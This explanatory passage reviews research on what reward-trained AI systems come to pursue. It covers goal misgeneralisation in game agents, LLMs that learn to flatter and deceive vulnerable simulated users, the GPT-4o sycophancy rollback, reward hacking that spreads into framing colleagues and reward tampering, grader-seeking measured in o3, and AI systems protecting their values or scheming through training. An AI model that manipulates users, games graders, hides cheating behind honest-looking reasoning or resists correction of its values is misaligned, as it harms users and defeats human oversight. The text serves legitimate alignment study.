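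A filter can fail under a wide search too, because the system's other goals give it a reason to find whatever passes. If a filter wrongly accepts one harmful plan in 10,000, a program that considers a million harmful but profitable plans will find about 100 that pass. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously and also worries about how much weight to give a prohibition. A system may override a weak prohibition, but an absolute one may make it too cautious to be useful. He thinks developers can reduce the danger by limiting what a system can do, so that a gap in the filter leads to fewer disasters.

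He also worries that strange motives make a system's behaviour harder to predict, and that a system could behave well in testing only because it is waiting for an opportunity. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on systems that are more intelligent than people and have drives nobody understands, and he wants researchers to use earlier systems to find a better way.

### What would favour each side

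An experimenter could let a trained planner consider more and more plans without changing its values, and have people judge the outcomes without seeing its scores. Turner's view would gain support if the outcomes kept improving along with the scores, and if planners managing their own thinking avoided the kind of search that produces misleading plans. Worsening outcomes despite rising scores would support his critics, especially if planners chose wider searches themselves.

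Evaluation-child and value-child should also react differently to having a mistake corrected. Suppose researchers find that a companion program overestimates how much its user enjoys long conversations, and offer to correct the estimate. A program that wants the user to be happy should accept, since better information will help it, while one that wants high estimates should refuse, because the correction will lower them. The test works only for mistakes of fact. If the program has come to value long conversations themselves, it may refuse for the same reason that value-child would refuse to become lazy.

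To help settle the dispute over errors, researchers could train networks of several sizes in the same way and measure how much computing power an attacker needs to find a serious mistake in each. If that amount rose much faster than the computing power used for training, Christiano's prediction would look better, and if it hardly rose, Yudkowsky's would. To test Carlsmith's argument, researchers would instead need to measure how often a slightly wrong concept leads to harmful actions in new situations, while the system is pursuing a goal that gives it a reason to find where the concept is wrong.

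## What experiments show trained systems pursue

A system trained with reward might pursue the goal its designers intended, something that usually accompanies that goal, a step on the way to it, or the reward itself. When all of these would lead to the same actions, researchers can't tell from the system's behavior which one it pursues. So they train the system in one kind of situation and test it in another, where these goals would lead to different actions.

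### Keys and chests

In 2019 Matthew Barnett suggested a simple game for testing what a trained agent pursues. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it reaches, and if it reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens and none for collecting keys, so keys are useful only for opening chests.

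In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) built the game and trained agents to play it. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could lead to another reward. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. With five chests and ten keys, for example, an agent that pursues opened chests needs only five keys, while an agent that pursues keys will go after all ten.

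Every key was worth collecting in training, but only half were in the test mazes. The trained agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally, an agent tried to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying, and spent the rest of the game doing this while chests remained unopened.

Collecting surplus keys usually reduced the agents' discounted reward only slightly. The agents learned with a discount of 0.999 per move, so a twenty-move detour lowers the value of the next chest by only about 2%. Langosco and colleagues report that the agents received much less reward in the test mazes than in training, but not how often they collected keys they didn't need. The maximum possible reward may also have differed between the two kinds of maze.

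It is also unclear how to describe what the agents learned. The researchers describe it as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, but "collect all the keys, then open the chests" would also fit most of the behaviour. Either could be a value or just a habit. Ward and colleagues' test for when a means has become an end doesn't settle which, because these agents didn't adapt when circumstances changed.

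### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a platform game, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin placed anywhere they could reach. In the test, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They collected the coin somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it had some influence on their behavior.

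The reward in this experiment was correct, but running to the right always earned it in training. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making people happy would always earn its reward by seeking laughter if those people laughed only when they were happy.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it. An agent that always ran right would still have earned at least about 98% of the available reward, so a small but consistent difference in reward was enough for agents to mostly learn to follow the coin. This bears on the objection to Turner that an agent may never replace a habit that already earns 90% of the available reward. But these agents met misplaced coins from the start of training, whereas the objection concerns habits that have already formed.

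Varied training helped less in a maze game. The agents were first trained with a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and when the researchers moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. These agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large, perhaps because the corner remained a good place to look. So a designer who adds a few unusual cases to a companion program's training can't assume they will be unusual enough.

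The two parts of the CoinRun agents learned different things. The *actor* chooses the moves, and the *critic* estimates the value of each situation and helps to train the actor. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the final wall passable, the critic gave its highest value to the position just in front of the wall, but the actor ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

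Someone reading the agent's values from its critic would have predicted that it would stop at the wall. Byrnes's plan depends on reading and editing stored values, but in a system that uses those values to choose its plans. Editing the critic in the CoinRun agents after training would not have changed their behavior, because the actor doesn't use the critic to choose actions.

To distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from simply failing, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes through a test. On one, the agent has some goal $R$ and moves toward it. On the other, it is a "device" $d$ that follows a fixed rule about what to do in response to each observation. With $\eta$ as the weight given to each goal or rule in advance, an agent that earns little reward counts as pursuing a wrong goal if, on average over its paths,

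$$\sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \;>\; \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

They tested this on paths they had constructed on a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, the calculation gave a probability above 99.9% that the path came from an agent with a goal. For paths that wandered at random until they reached a familiar route, it gave about 7%. The method needs a list of possible goals, which is easy to write for a grid but infeasible for a conversation. In more complex settings, researchers have to judge more informally from behaviour whether a system has a goal.

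### Yellow, or a line, or neither

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials where the red line was in its way. The obvious interpretation is that it had learned to pursue yellow things.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to test that claim. They used a simpler maze to remove some unfairness from the original game, where shrinking the picture for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. In the new maze, most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

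All of these agents had the same reward and training procedure. They differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting state and the levels it trains on. Their behaviour probably differed because of how computers store colour. A picture consists of separate amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent could therefore detect the yellow line through either the red channel or the green one, and nothing in training favoured either. In a test with a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents split roughly evenly between the two.

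A green line looks much like the old target to an agent that relies on the green channel, but an agent that relies on the red channel may hardly see it. Many of these agents pursued whatever was bright in one channel, rather than yellow things or lines, so asking whether they pursued colour or shape was probably the wrong question. The channel was only part of the explanation, since an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how it chose between the gem and the red line. Of another 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

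Two companion programs trained the same way could therefore behave alike with every user in training and pursue different things afterwards, so testing one may not show whether to trust the other. But the maze gave the agents very little to learn from, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek allow that more complex agents might form a real preference for colour or shape. The maze agents also had no equivalent of the large amount of text about happiness that a language model is trained on before it receives any reward.

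### Learning from a thumbs-up

In these games the reward was correct, but a language model trained on people's approval is rewarded for a proxy for their good. To see which of the two it pursues, researchers need to test it with users who approve of things that are bad for them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, created such users by simulation. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. In each round it talked to users played by other language models, which rated its replies. Training made the kinds of reply that earned a thumbs-up more likely and those that earned a thumbs-down less likely, and then the next round began. They used four settings:

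| Setting | How approval and benefit differ | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user wants encouragement for a harmful habit | To encourage it |
| Booking | The booking fails, but the user can't see this | To claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | The user enjoys a harmful choice and then gives higher ratings | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | The user likes to hear agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

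The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models of several sizes.

Harmful encouragement would be easy to detect if a model gave it to everyone, so in the therapy setting Williams and colleagues made only some users respond well to it. These users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It responded differently to two descriptions that differed only in the user's character.

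Concern for users can't explain why the model treated vulnerable users differently, because they needed good advice at least as much as the others. The model's behaviour is consistent with pursuing approval, but also with a learned rule about which kinds of users like which kinds of replies, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. In CoinRun, too, 2% of levels taught many agents to follow the coin. A few cases can teach a system to distinguish two situations, and the reward determines how it acts in each.

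The researchers also had a trained model write out private reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. This doesn't prove that the model deceived itself, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But a designer who searched the reasoning for concern about wellbeing would have found plenty of it alongside the harmful advice.

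The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples improved the model's results on standard safety tests but did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, this filtering led the model to stop falsely claiming success and instead talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Published tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, and they showed none when 2% of users were vulnerable.

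No real people took part in the experiments. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic, but argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback. Most conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on up to ten turns was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about what happens when a companion program and its user talk for years.

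### The GPT-4o update

A similar but much milder case occurred with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with people too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

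OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. One update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 and a flattering one 6, while users' button ratings give them 5 and 9. If the button ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. The order switches at one third, so the trained model can start flattering people without any change in the scores either signal gives.

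OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and how much people used the model. A model that had learned to attract approval would do well on these measures. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on overoptimisation, a fault shared by the proxy and the gold model would have gone unnoticed in the same way.

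This is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment would be, because OpenAI had changed several things together, including how the model used memory and newer data, and didn't publish a comparison in which it removed only the button signal. It called its explanation an early assessment. In its initial statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

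The episode also offers some support for Neth's "chill optimization", in which designers stop optimizing a proxy when it begins to do harm. OpenAI noticed the problem within about two days and could go back to an older model. But this failure was unusually visible, and one that developed more slowly might have gone on for much longer.

Anderson and colleagues expect sycophancy wherever training rewards affirmation, because a model may learn to treat emotional support as if it meant endorsing the user's beliefs. They point to reports of users who became afraid or unsure what was real while an assistant kept affirming their interpretation. Family members who later read the conversations thought the users had taken ordinary supportive phrases as evidence for that interpretation. Such reports can't establish how often this happens or whether rewarding affirmation caused it.

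Newer models are still sometimes sycophantic. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes figures from Anthropic's study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier detected sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Users of a companion program would probably bring up relationships a lot. The figures don't show how much of the sycophancy comes from reward and how much from the text Claude learned from earlier.

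### Cheating on one task and behaving badly on others

A model that finds a way to cheat at coding tasks might learn only that trick, or it might learn more broadly to get rewards by any means. In November 2025 Anthropic reported evidence for the broader effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes the experiment and their attempt to repeat it at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic told models about possible cheats, either in their instructions or by training them on invented documents, then trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheats earned reward. The models that learned to cheat also behaved badly on unrelated tests.

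Golechha and colleagues used openly available models and their own coding tasks. The models regularly learned to cheat, even when the instructions described the cheats and asked the models not to use them. Misbehaviour beyond these cheats was sometimes extreme, but it was much less consistent and varied with the model and the test.

Much of it came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague. After training with the invented documents, two runs of a small model with different random seeds framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of cases. Two runs of a larger model did so in 25% and 15%. Their rates on most of the other tests were far lower. As with the coloured lines, what a model does outside training can depend partly on chance.

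In two of the four models, the invented documents increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had reported no such increase. Some of the bad behaviour in the replication may therefore come from reading about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it. Comparing the models with others trained on the same tasks without working cheats helps separate these two causes. One of the worst-behaved models stands out less in this comparison, because its comparison model had also become somewhat worse.

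The replication also suggests that a model's reasoning may not reveal its motives. When training penalised drifting from the original model, some models still cheated but wrote as if they were solving the problem honestly. These models showed less misbehaviour beyond the cheating itself than models that reasoned openly about the cheat. Golechha and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorised the trick instead of thinking it through.

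Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later tried a larger version in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to do serious harm and to tamper with its own reward if that would raise its score, and its reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks in these tests.

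The same model appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader, or no bad action that would earn a high score. Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or of reward-seeking beyond the task in hand. They think it would be hard to detect anything wrong with the model using ordinary tests of behaviour.

A model that is willing to tamper with its own reward goes beyond specification gaming, and Turner had named such interference as part of what would prove him wrong. But he was talking about standard training, and Qi and colleagues used environments they knew were faulty. They regard this setup as a plausible stand-in for a real training run whose developers made little effort to prevent cheating. The more faults developers miss, the closer ordinary training comes to it.

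### Does it matter to the model who is grading?

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) change what a model believes about its grader and test whether its behaviour changes to match. They do this because a model's writing doesn't reliably show whether it is trying to please its grader. It may do so without mentioning the grader, or mention the grader and still do what the user wants. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems.

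They take two copies of a model and train each on invented articles and textbook passages. One copy learns that graders like a certain style of computer code and that the developer prefers a different one. The other copy learns the reverse. Then both copies write code, and the researchers calculate

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader likes it, developer doesn't}) - \text{rate}(\text{developer likes it, grader doesn't})$$

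where each rate is how often that copy uses the style. If one copy uses it 80% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both sides has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the developer has a negative gap. The conflict between the two is important. A model that merely learned that graders like a style might use it because it assumed that everyone does, or because the articles had put the style in its mind.

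The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. When they set other authorities against each other, such as users and the developer, the gaps stayed comparatively small. The training seems to have made the model attend more to graders in particular, rather than making it more obedient in general.

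The choice between two coding styles matters little, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs. One copy had learned that graders reward finishing the job by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. Late in training, the model's honesty depended much more on these beliefs than it had early on. A companion program like this might be kind to its user because it believes that graders reward kindness, and its developers couldn't rely on that kindness once it thought nobody was grading.

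Two checks suggest that the measure captures what it should. The researchers trained models to defer to the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short coding tasks each model's largest gap favoured the authority it had been trained to defer to. They also compared OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b with a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The average grader gap was 33 points for the original and 86 for the cheating version. The gap changed far less in a second cheating model, which had learned the habit less strongly.

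Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reveal whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means, for example to avoid having its other goals changed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that motives similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks. The o3 results also come from versions without safety training, so they don't establish how the released model would behave. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in one incident outside the laboratory seemed mainly interested in understanding how their scorer worked.

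*RL creates split personas* proposes a different explanation for why models can cheat badly in some settings and behave well in others. On this view, reinforcement learning trains a model to adopt whichever character is most likely to earn reward in each context, along with that character's beliefs and values. The post reports no new experiments. Both this account and the reward-seeking one predict the good behaviour that Qi and colleagues saw when no grader was apparent. Their predictions might differ in a setting that has an obvious grader but resembles nothing from training. A reward-seeker should still try to please the grader there, while a model with a character for each familiar context might not.

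### When a valued step stops helping

The game-playing agents saw only the screen, so they had no way to think about a grader, and they ended up pursuing keys, corners and the right-hand side. Language models know what graders are before reinforcement learning begins, and some have come to pursue the grader, as Turner's later view would suggest. A designer therefore can't predict from the keys and chests agents whether a companion program would come to pursue something like the keys or the grader itself.

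These experiments do show that systems learn instrumental values and can keep them after they stop being useful. For a companion program, reassurance might have the same role as the key. Suppose that in training 95 of every 100 worries that users mention turn out to be harmless. Reassuring people then usually helps them, and a program that comes to value it will do a lot of good. If the same program later talks mostly to people who have good reason to see a doctor, it may go on reassuring them. The agent that climbed to the top of the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge* had a different problem, since its reward had favoured the ladder itself. The companion program's reward could be right throughout training, and valuing reassurance could still mislead it afterwards.

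The CoinRun results suggest including more users with serious worries in training. This would help if the program's reward depended on how those users fared, but it might not if the reward depended on their approval at the end of the conversation, because many of them might still prefer to hear that nothing was wrong. When Williams and colleagues trained a model with varied users, it learned which of them it could mislead.

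## Should a system's values keep updating towards its reward?

Further training might stop a companion program from giving misplaced reassurance, but it could also worsen the values of a program that already cares about its users. If that program is rewarded whenever users say they are happy, it might learn that nagging them to say so works as well as helping them. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that designers of brain-like AI have to choose between these dangers. If a system's desires keep updating, they come to fit the reward function too closely, including its flaws, which he calls *over-sculpting*. If the updates stop, early mistakes remain and the system is unprepared for new situations, which he calls *under-sculpting*.

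### Learning facts and changing desires

Byrnes describes two learning algorithms that run side by side. One learns about the world and finds plans, and the other, something like temporal-difference learning, updates desires based on the reward. For example, hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda teaches someone a fact without changing what they want, while trying a new activity and enjoying it leads them to want it again.

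Designers can't stop a system from learning facts about the world, because the system would soon be useless without new knowledge. Pausing updates to its desires is more feasible. The system would go without some useful habits, but Byrnes thinks planning could replace many of them.

Suppose a companion program gets a reward of 10 on every evening when its user reports being happy. Talking through the user's problems produces that report four times out of five, so the program has learned a value of 8 for helping. It has never pestered anyone for a good report, so pestering has a value of 0. Pestering always works, though, and now and then the program does it by accident. With a learning rate of 0.5, and counting only that evening's reward, the values run like this:

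| Evenings of pestering so far | Value of pestering | Value of helping | What the program prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | Helping |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | Helping |
| 2 | 7.5 | 8 | Helping |
| 3 | 8.75 | 8 | Pestering |

The program goes on helping if the designers stop the updates after the second accident, but stopping after the third fixes the wrong preference in place. Byrnes calls this dependence on the order of events *path-dependence*. He considers it a minor problem, but it makes under-sculpted systems harder to reason about. With an over-sculpted system, people can at least examine the reward function to see what would score highest.

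### A concept that runs out

Now suppose the designers stopped in time, and the program cares about its users' happiness as it understood happiness that day. In everyone it has met, enjoying life went together with getting what one wants. Its concept could then be any mixture of the two:

$$\text{happiness} = w \times \text{enjoyment} + (1-w) \times \text{satisfied wishes}$$

If a program measures happiness as $w$ times enjoyment plus $1-w$ times satisfied wishes, and both are 1 for every happy person in training and 0 for every unhappy one, then every value of $w$ between 0 and 1 gives the same answers, so training doesn't determine $w$. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, imagines a humanoid race genetically engineered to strongly want to be slaves but not enjoy it. Their enjoyment is 0 and their satisfied wishes are 1, so their happiness is $1-w$. A program with a $w$ of 0.8 gives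 them 0.2 and one with a $w$ of 0.3 gives them 0.7, even though the two programs agree about everyone in training.

Armstrong calls the underlying problem *model splintering* in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). It occurs when the features a system uses to describe the world stop fitting the world, or when the system moves to a new description that lacks them. Goals defined in the old terms then lose their clear meaning. *Concept extrapolation* is the skill of carrying a concept safely from the situation that defined it to a more general one. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Extrapolation* that AI alignment requires this skill. Armstrong's *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026) lists minds that might test a concept of happiness, such as imperfect uploads, hive-minds, and human-like minds created with inhuman preferences.

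Resuming the updates would give the program an answer about the engineered slaves, but not necessarily a good one. If they reported being happy because they had what they wanted, the reward would push $w$ down, whether or not their lives were going well.

Factual beliefs are easier to extend than values because evidence can correct them. *Value generalisation 2* (2026), also by Armstrong, points out that a system could drop the concept of a human from its science and predict the movements of atoms instead, and experiments would show whether this worked. But no experiment could show whether the system should also drop humans from its values.

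### Why flourishing seems easier than it is

People also face cases that their concepts never covered, and they usually reach some opinion. Byrnes thinks this makes the problem look easier than it is. "Flourishing" is partly another word for "good", so when you ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, you imagine it from several angles and notice how you feel about it. The answer seems right to you because you are using your whole moral sense. A system with an installed concept of flourishing has only the associations it learned. Faced with the engineered slaves, it might form a preference more or less at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or replace the old concept with new ones that it has no feelings about.

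One objection is that language models already discuss such cases sensibly. Byrnes answers that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so these cases aren't really new to the models. A commenter on his post disagreed, and thinks people get much of their morality from culture and explicit reasoning, which a model can also learn. The commenter would rather have Claude Opus rule the world than a randomly chosen human. Byrnes conceded that he might have been thinking about this part wrongly, though he expects future systems to rely less on imitating people.

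*Value generalisation 2* reports Armstrong's test of a recent model, Claude Fable 5, using an old joke in which Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes produced a plucked chicken. Armstrong described Diogenes as holding a small pale fellow by the neck and claiming that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model concluded that the fellow was clearly human and never suggested that he might be a chicken. Armstrong thinks models are good at weighing concepts but poor at noticing when someone has given them the wrong ones. A commenter objected that the model had only a few words to go on, whereas anyone present would have seen a chicken. That seems a fair objection to a single test, although a companion program also learns about its user's life mostly from what the user chooses to describe.

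### Asking, or hedging

Armstrong's remedy is for the system to generate several ways to extend a concept, then either ask a person which one they meant or act cautiously under all of them. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* tests the first step with the pictures of faces that have "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on them.

His example of caution is a system trained on videos of happy people. The designers might have wanted happy people ($R_1$) or videos of happy people ($R_2$). Armstrong suggests that a system unsure which they meant could maximise

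$$R = \ln R_1 + \ln R_2$$

Suppose the system has a budget of 1,000, making one person happy costs 10, and making a video costs 0.1. If it maximized the sum of the two counts, it would make 10,000 videos and make nobody happy. If it maximized the sum of their logarithms, it would spend half the budget on each, which gives 5,000 videos and 50 happy people. The split would stay equal however cheap videos became.

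But hedging only helps if the right reading is on the list, and every wrong reading uses up part of the budget. If the system had 99 other readings, each requiring separate spending, people would get 1% of the budget. Hedging therefore suits a system with a few plausible readings better than one that has no idea what its designers meant.

Asking people is also harder than it sounds. Researchers can look at a picture that is ambiguous to an image classifier, but for a concept deep inside a general system, somebody has to work out how to put the question. The designers could motivate the system to find out what people want, but then its safety would depend on that motivation. Armstrong adds that the concepts of "informed" and "uncoerced" feedback also need extending. For example, if a child is in danger, people would want a system to tell the parents to act at once, without a full explanation,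 but they wouldn't want it to let the danger develop so that it could give that order.

A system can know what people value without pursuing it, so in the second part of *Value generalisation theory of change*, Armstrong wants designers to build the skill of extending concepts into the system's goals. He admits that a general version of this skill would also make AI more capable, including at things nobody wants.

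Another possibility is to choose a goal so precise that it never needs extending. Happiness is already too imprecise for this. Byrnes knows of no concept that would stay precise in every future a system could bring about, be safe for a powerful system to pursue single-mindedly, and be useful, though he doesn't rule one out.

### Stopping some updates but not others

The simplest way to limit updating is to freeze all of a system's desires at a set time, much as engineers stop training a network before it starts fitting noise in its data. This assumes that the system learns the intended desire before the flawed version, which Byrnes doubts. "Don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require a model of what the other person believes, so neither is obviously simpler. But getting caught immediately annoys someone, so he expects a system to learn the second desire first,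 in which case freezing early would preserve the flawed version.

A more selective version lets learned values keep updating but limits how large they can get. In Byrnes's 2023 plan, for example, a cap could stop the learned value of recharging the battery from overtaking the value of flourishing. If flourishing has a value of 10 and no learned value may exceed 5, recharging stays below flourishing. But the cap doesn't define what flourishing means for an upload.

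A system might also limit its own updates. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this *deliberate incomplete exploration*, in which an agent avoids experiences that would change what it wants. In the example above, a program that cared about its users and understood its own training could see that pestering them for a few evenings would change its preferences, and choose not to do it. It might also have options that people lack, such as lowering its own learning rate or building a successor with different update rules.

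If a program protects its desires from further training, its designers would be glad only if those desires were good at the time. Turner's story about an AI that values diamonds relies on the AI protecting its interest in diamonds this way. The same protection would make it harder to correct a program's values.

An agent with plans for the distant future usually has a reason to protect its desires. Byrnes describes a man halfway through a long campaign for nuclear disarmament who refuses a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is, because his campaign would fail if he took it. But people often welcome changes in their desires as they get older, so Byrnes treats protecting one's desires as a strong default rather than a certainty. One critic replied that ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them, and that a much more capable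 AI would.

### Caring about distant aliens

The remaining option is a reward that depends on what the agent is thinking and updates some of the agent's reactions only in certain situations. Byrnes thinks human compassion works this way.

He imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it puts a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away to affect him, and saves 100,000 people from HIV. He presses it. The offers get worse each day, until on the tenth the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He refuses, though nobody would ever know. An AI in a laboratory might face a similar series of choices. It might break a small rule unnoticed, get a reward, learn that breaking rules unnoticed is good, and over time break bigger ones.

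Byrnes and the AI could both act badly without anyone finding out, but Byrnes says that thinking about the aliens' suffering hurts him immediately, whereas the AI loses reward only if somebody catches it. This feeling needs explaining, because the brain's built-in detectors respond to things such as human faces and voices, and he has never seen the aliens, who may not have faces.

His explanation is that the brain trains a predictor of these detectors' responses. When people are present, the predictor learns. When nobody is there, it stops learning but keeps working, and it can set off a real reward or punishment in response to a thought. A simplified version of the update is

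$$P \leftarrow P + \alpha\, g\,(h - P)$$

$P$ is the predictor's response to the thought of someone suffering, $h$ is the output of the built-in detectors, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is 1 if a person is present and 0 if not. Suppose $P$ has reached −10, a strong displeasure, and the sufferer then leaves, so that $h$ is 0. If $g$ were always 1 and $\alpha$ were 0.5, the displeasure would fade to −5, −2.5 and −1.25 over the next three thoughts, and the thinker would soon stop caring about anyone out of sight. Because $g$ is actually 0 once the sufferer leaves, $P$ stays at −10. The thinker's ordinary desires can keep updating, because the reward that shapes them includes this displeasure.

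Designers of a companion program might train a predictor of happiness only on people whose lives they had studied carefully. During ordinary conversations, the predictor would supply reward but stay frozen, so the program could not change it by pestering users for good reports. The program could still look for thoughts that the predictor overrates, as it could with any learned reward.

The same arrangement can preserve errors. If the idea of a spider frightens someone, each fright reinforces the fear, and encounters with thousands of harmless garden spiders may not correct it. A predictor that confused politeness with joy during training could be just as hard to correct. Byrnes thinks rewards that depend on thoughts are necessary for a safe system of this kind but far from sufficient. Curiosity is also such a reward, and he thinks it makes the safety problem worse.

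A commenter suspected that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button, and thought that fear of being caught explains more good behaviour than social instincts do. Another pointed out that for most of history people lived beside slaves and felt little for them. Byrnes mostly accepted this. He said that we should expect indifference from a learning algorithm, and that compassion needs an explanation. The human case shows that such a reward can work in some people, but not that it would work in a machine.

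### The child who went off sweets

In the comments on Byrnes's 2023 plan, he and a commenter argued about a child who loves sweets, eats too many, feels sick and then wants fewer. The commenter thought the child's desire had been serving a healthy body all along, though the child didn't know it, and that feeling sick helped the child's tastes fit that purpose better. On this view, a desire can seem terminal just because the person hasn't noticed what it serves.

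In Byrnes's account, the child valued sweets because they had brought reward, and that value changed when overeating brought a punishment from the brainstem. He did not appeal to any hidden purpose. He compared the process to a demon that edits people's desires. The commenter accepted the mechanism and preferred to call the old desire ill-considered rather than wrong, but objected to the demon comparison because the same process might also be how people become wiser.

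The two readings lead to different advice about AI. If updating corrects mistakes, designers should encourage it. The commenter expected any attempt to lock in good values to fail, and thought that a system clever enough to destroy humanity would also be clever enough not to throw away something it might value later. Byrnes worried about what the system wants when it plans. If it wants to wipe out humanity today, releases a plague tomorrow and feels terrible the day after, its values have improved too late to prevent the harm.

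I think they were both right about the child, and that their disagreement about AI depends on where the correction comes from. Feeling sick is decent evidence that the child has eaten badly, because evolution shaped the reaction in bodies that needed food and could be poisoned. An AI's reward has no such history, though its designers may supply a substitute. When a program's reward comes from users' reports, the same process that taught the child to stop wanting sweets teaches the program to pester users. More updating improves a desire only if the reward is a better guide than the desire itself. Even then, Byrnes's point about timing holds, because some decisions have to be made before the correction comes.

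### Earning reward to protect a goal

A system that wanted to keep its goals might do so by scoring as well as possible in training. Carlsmith examines this idea in his report on *scheming*, where an AI behaves well during training to gain power later. Under what he calls the *crystallisation hypothesis*, a model's goals basically stop changing once it games its training this way. The model already aims for the highest reward, so training doesn't push it towards different goals and only makes it more skilful.

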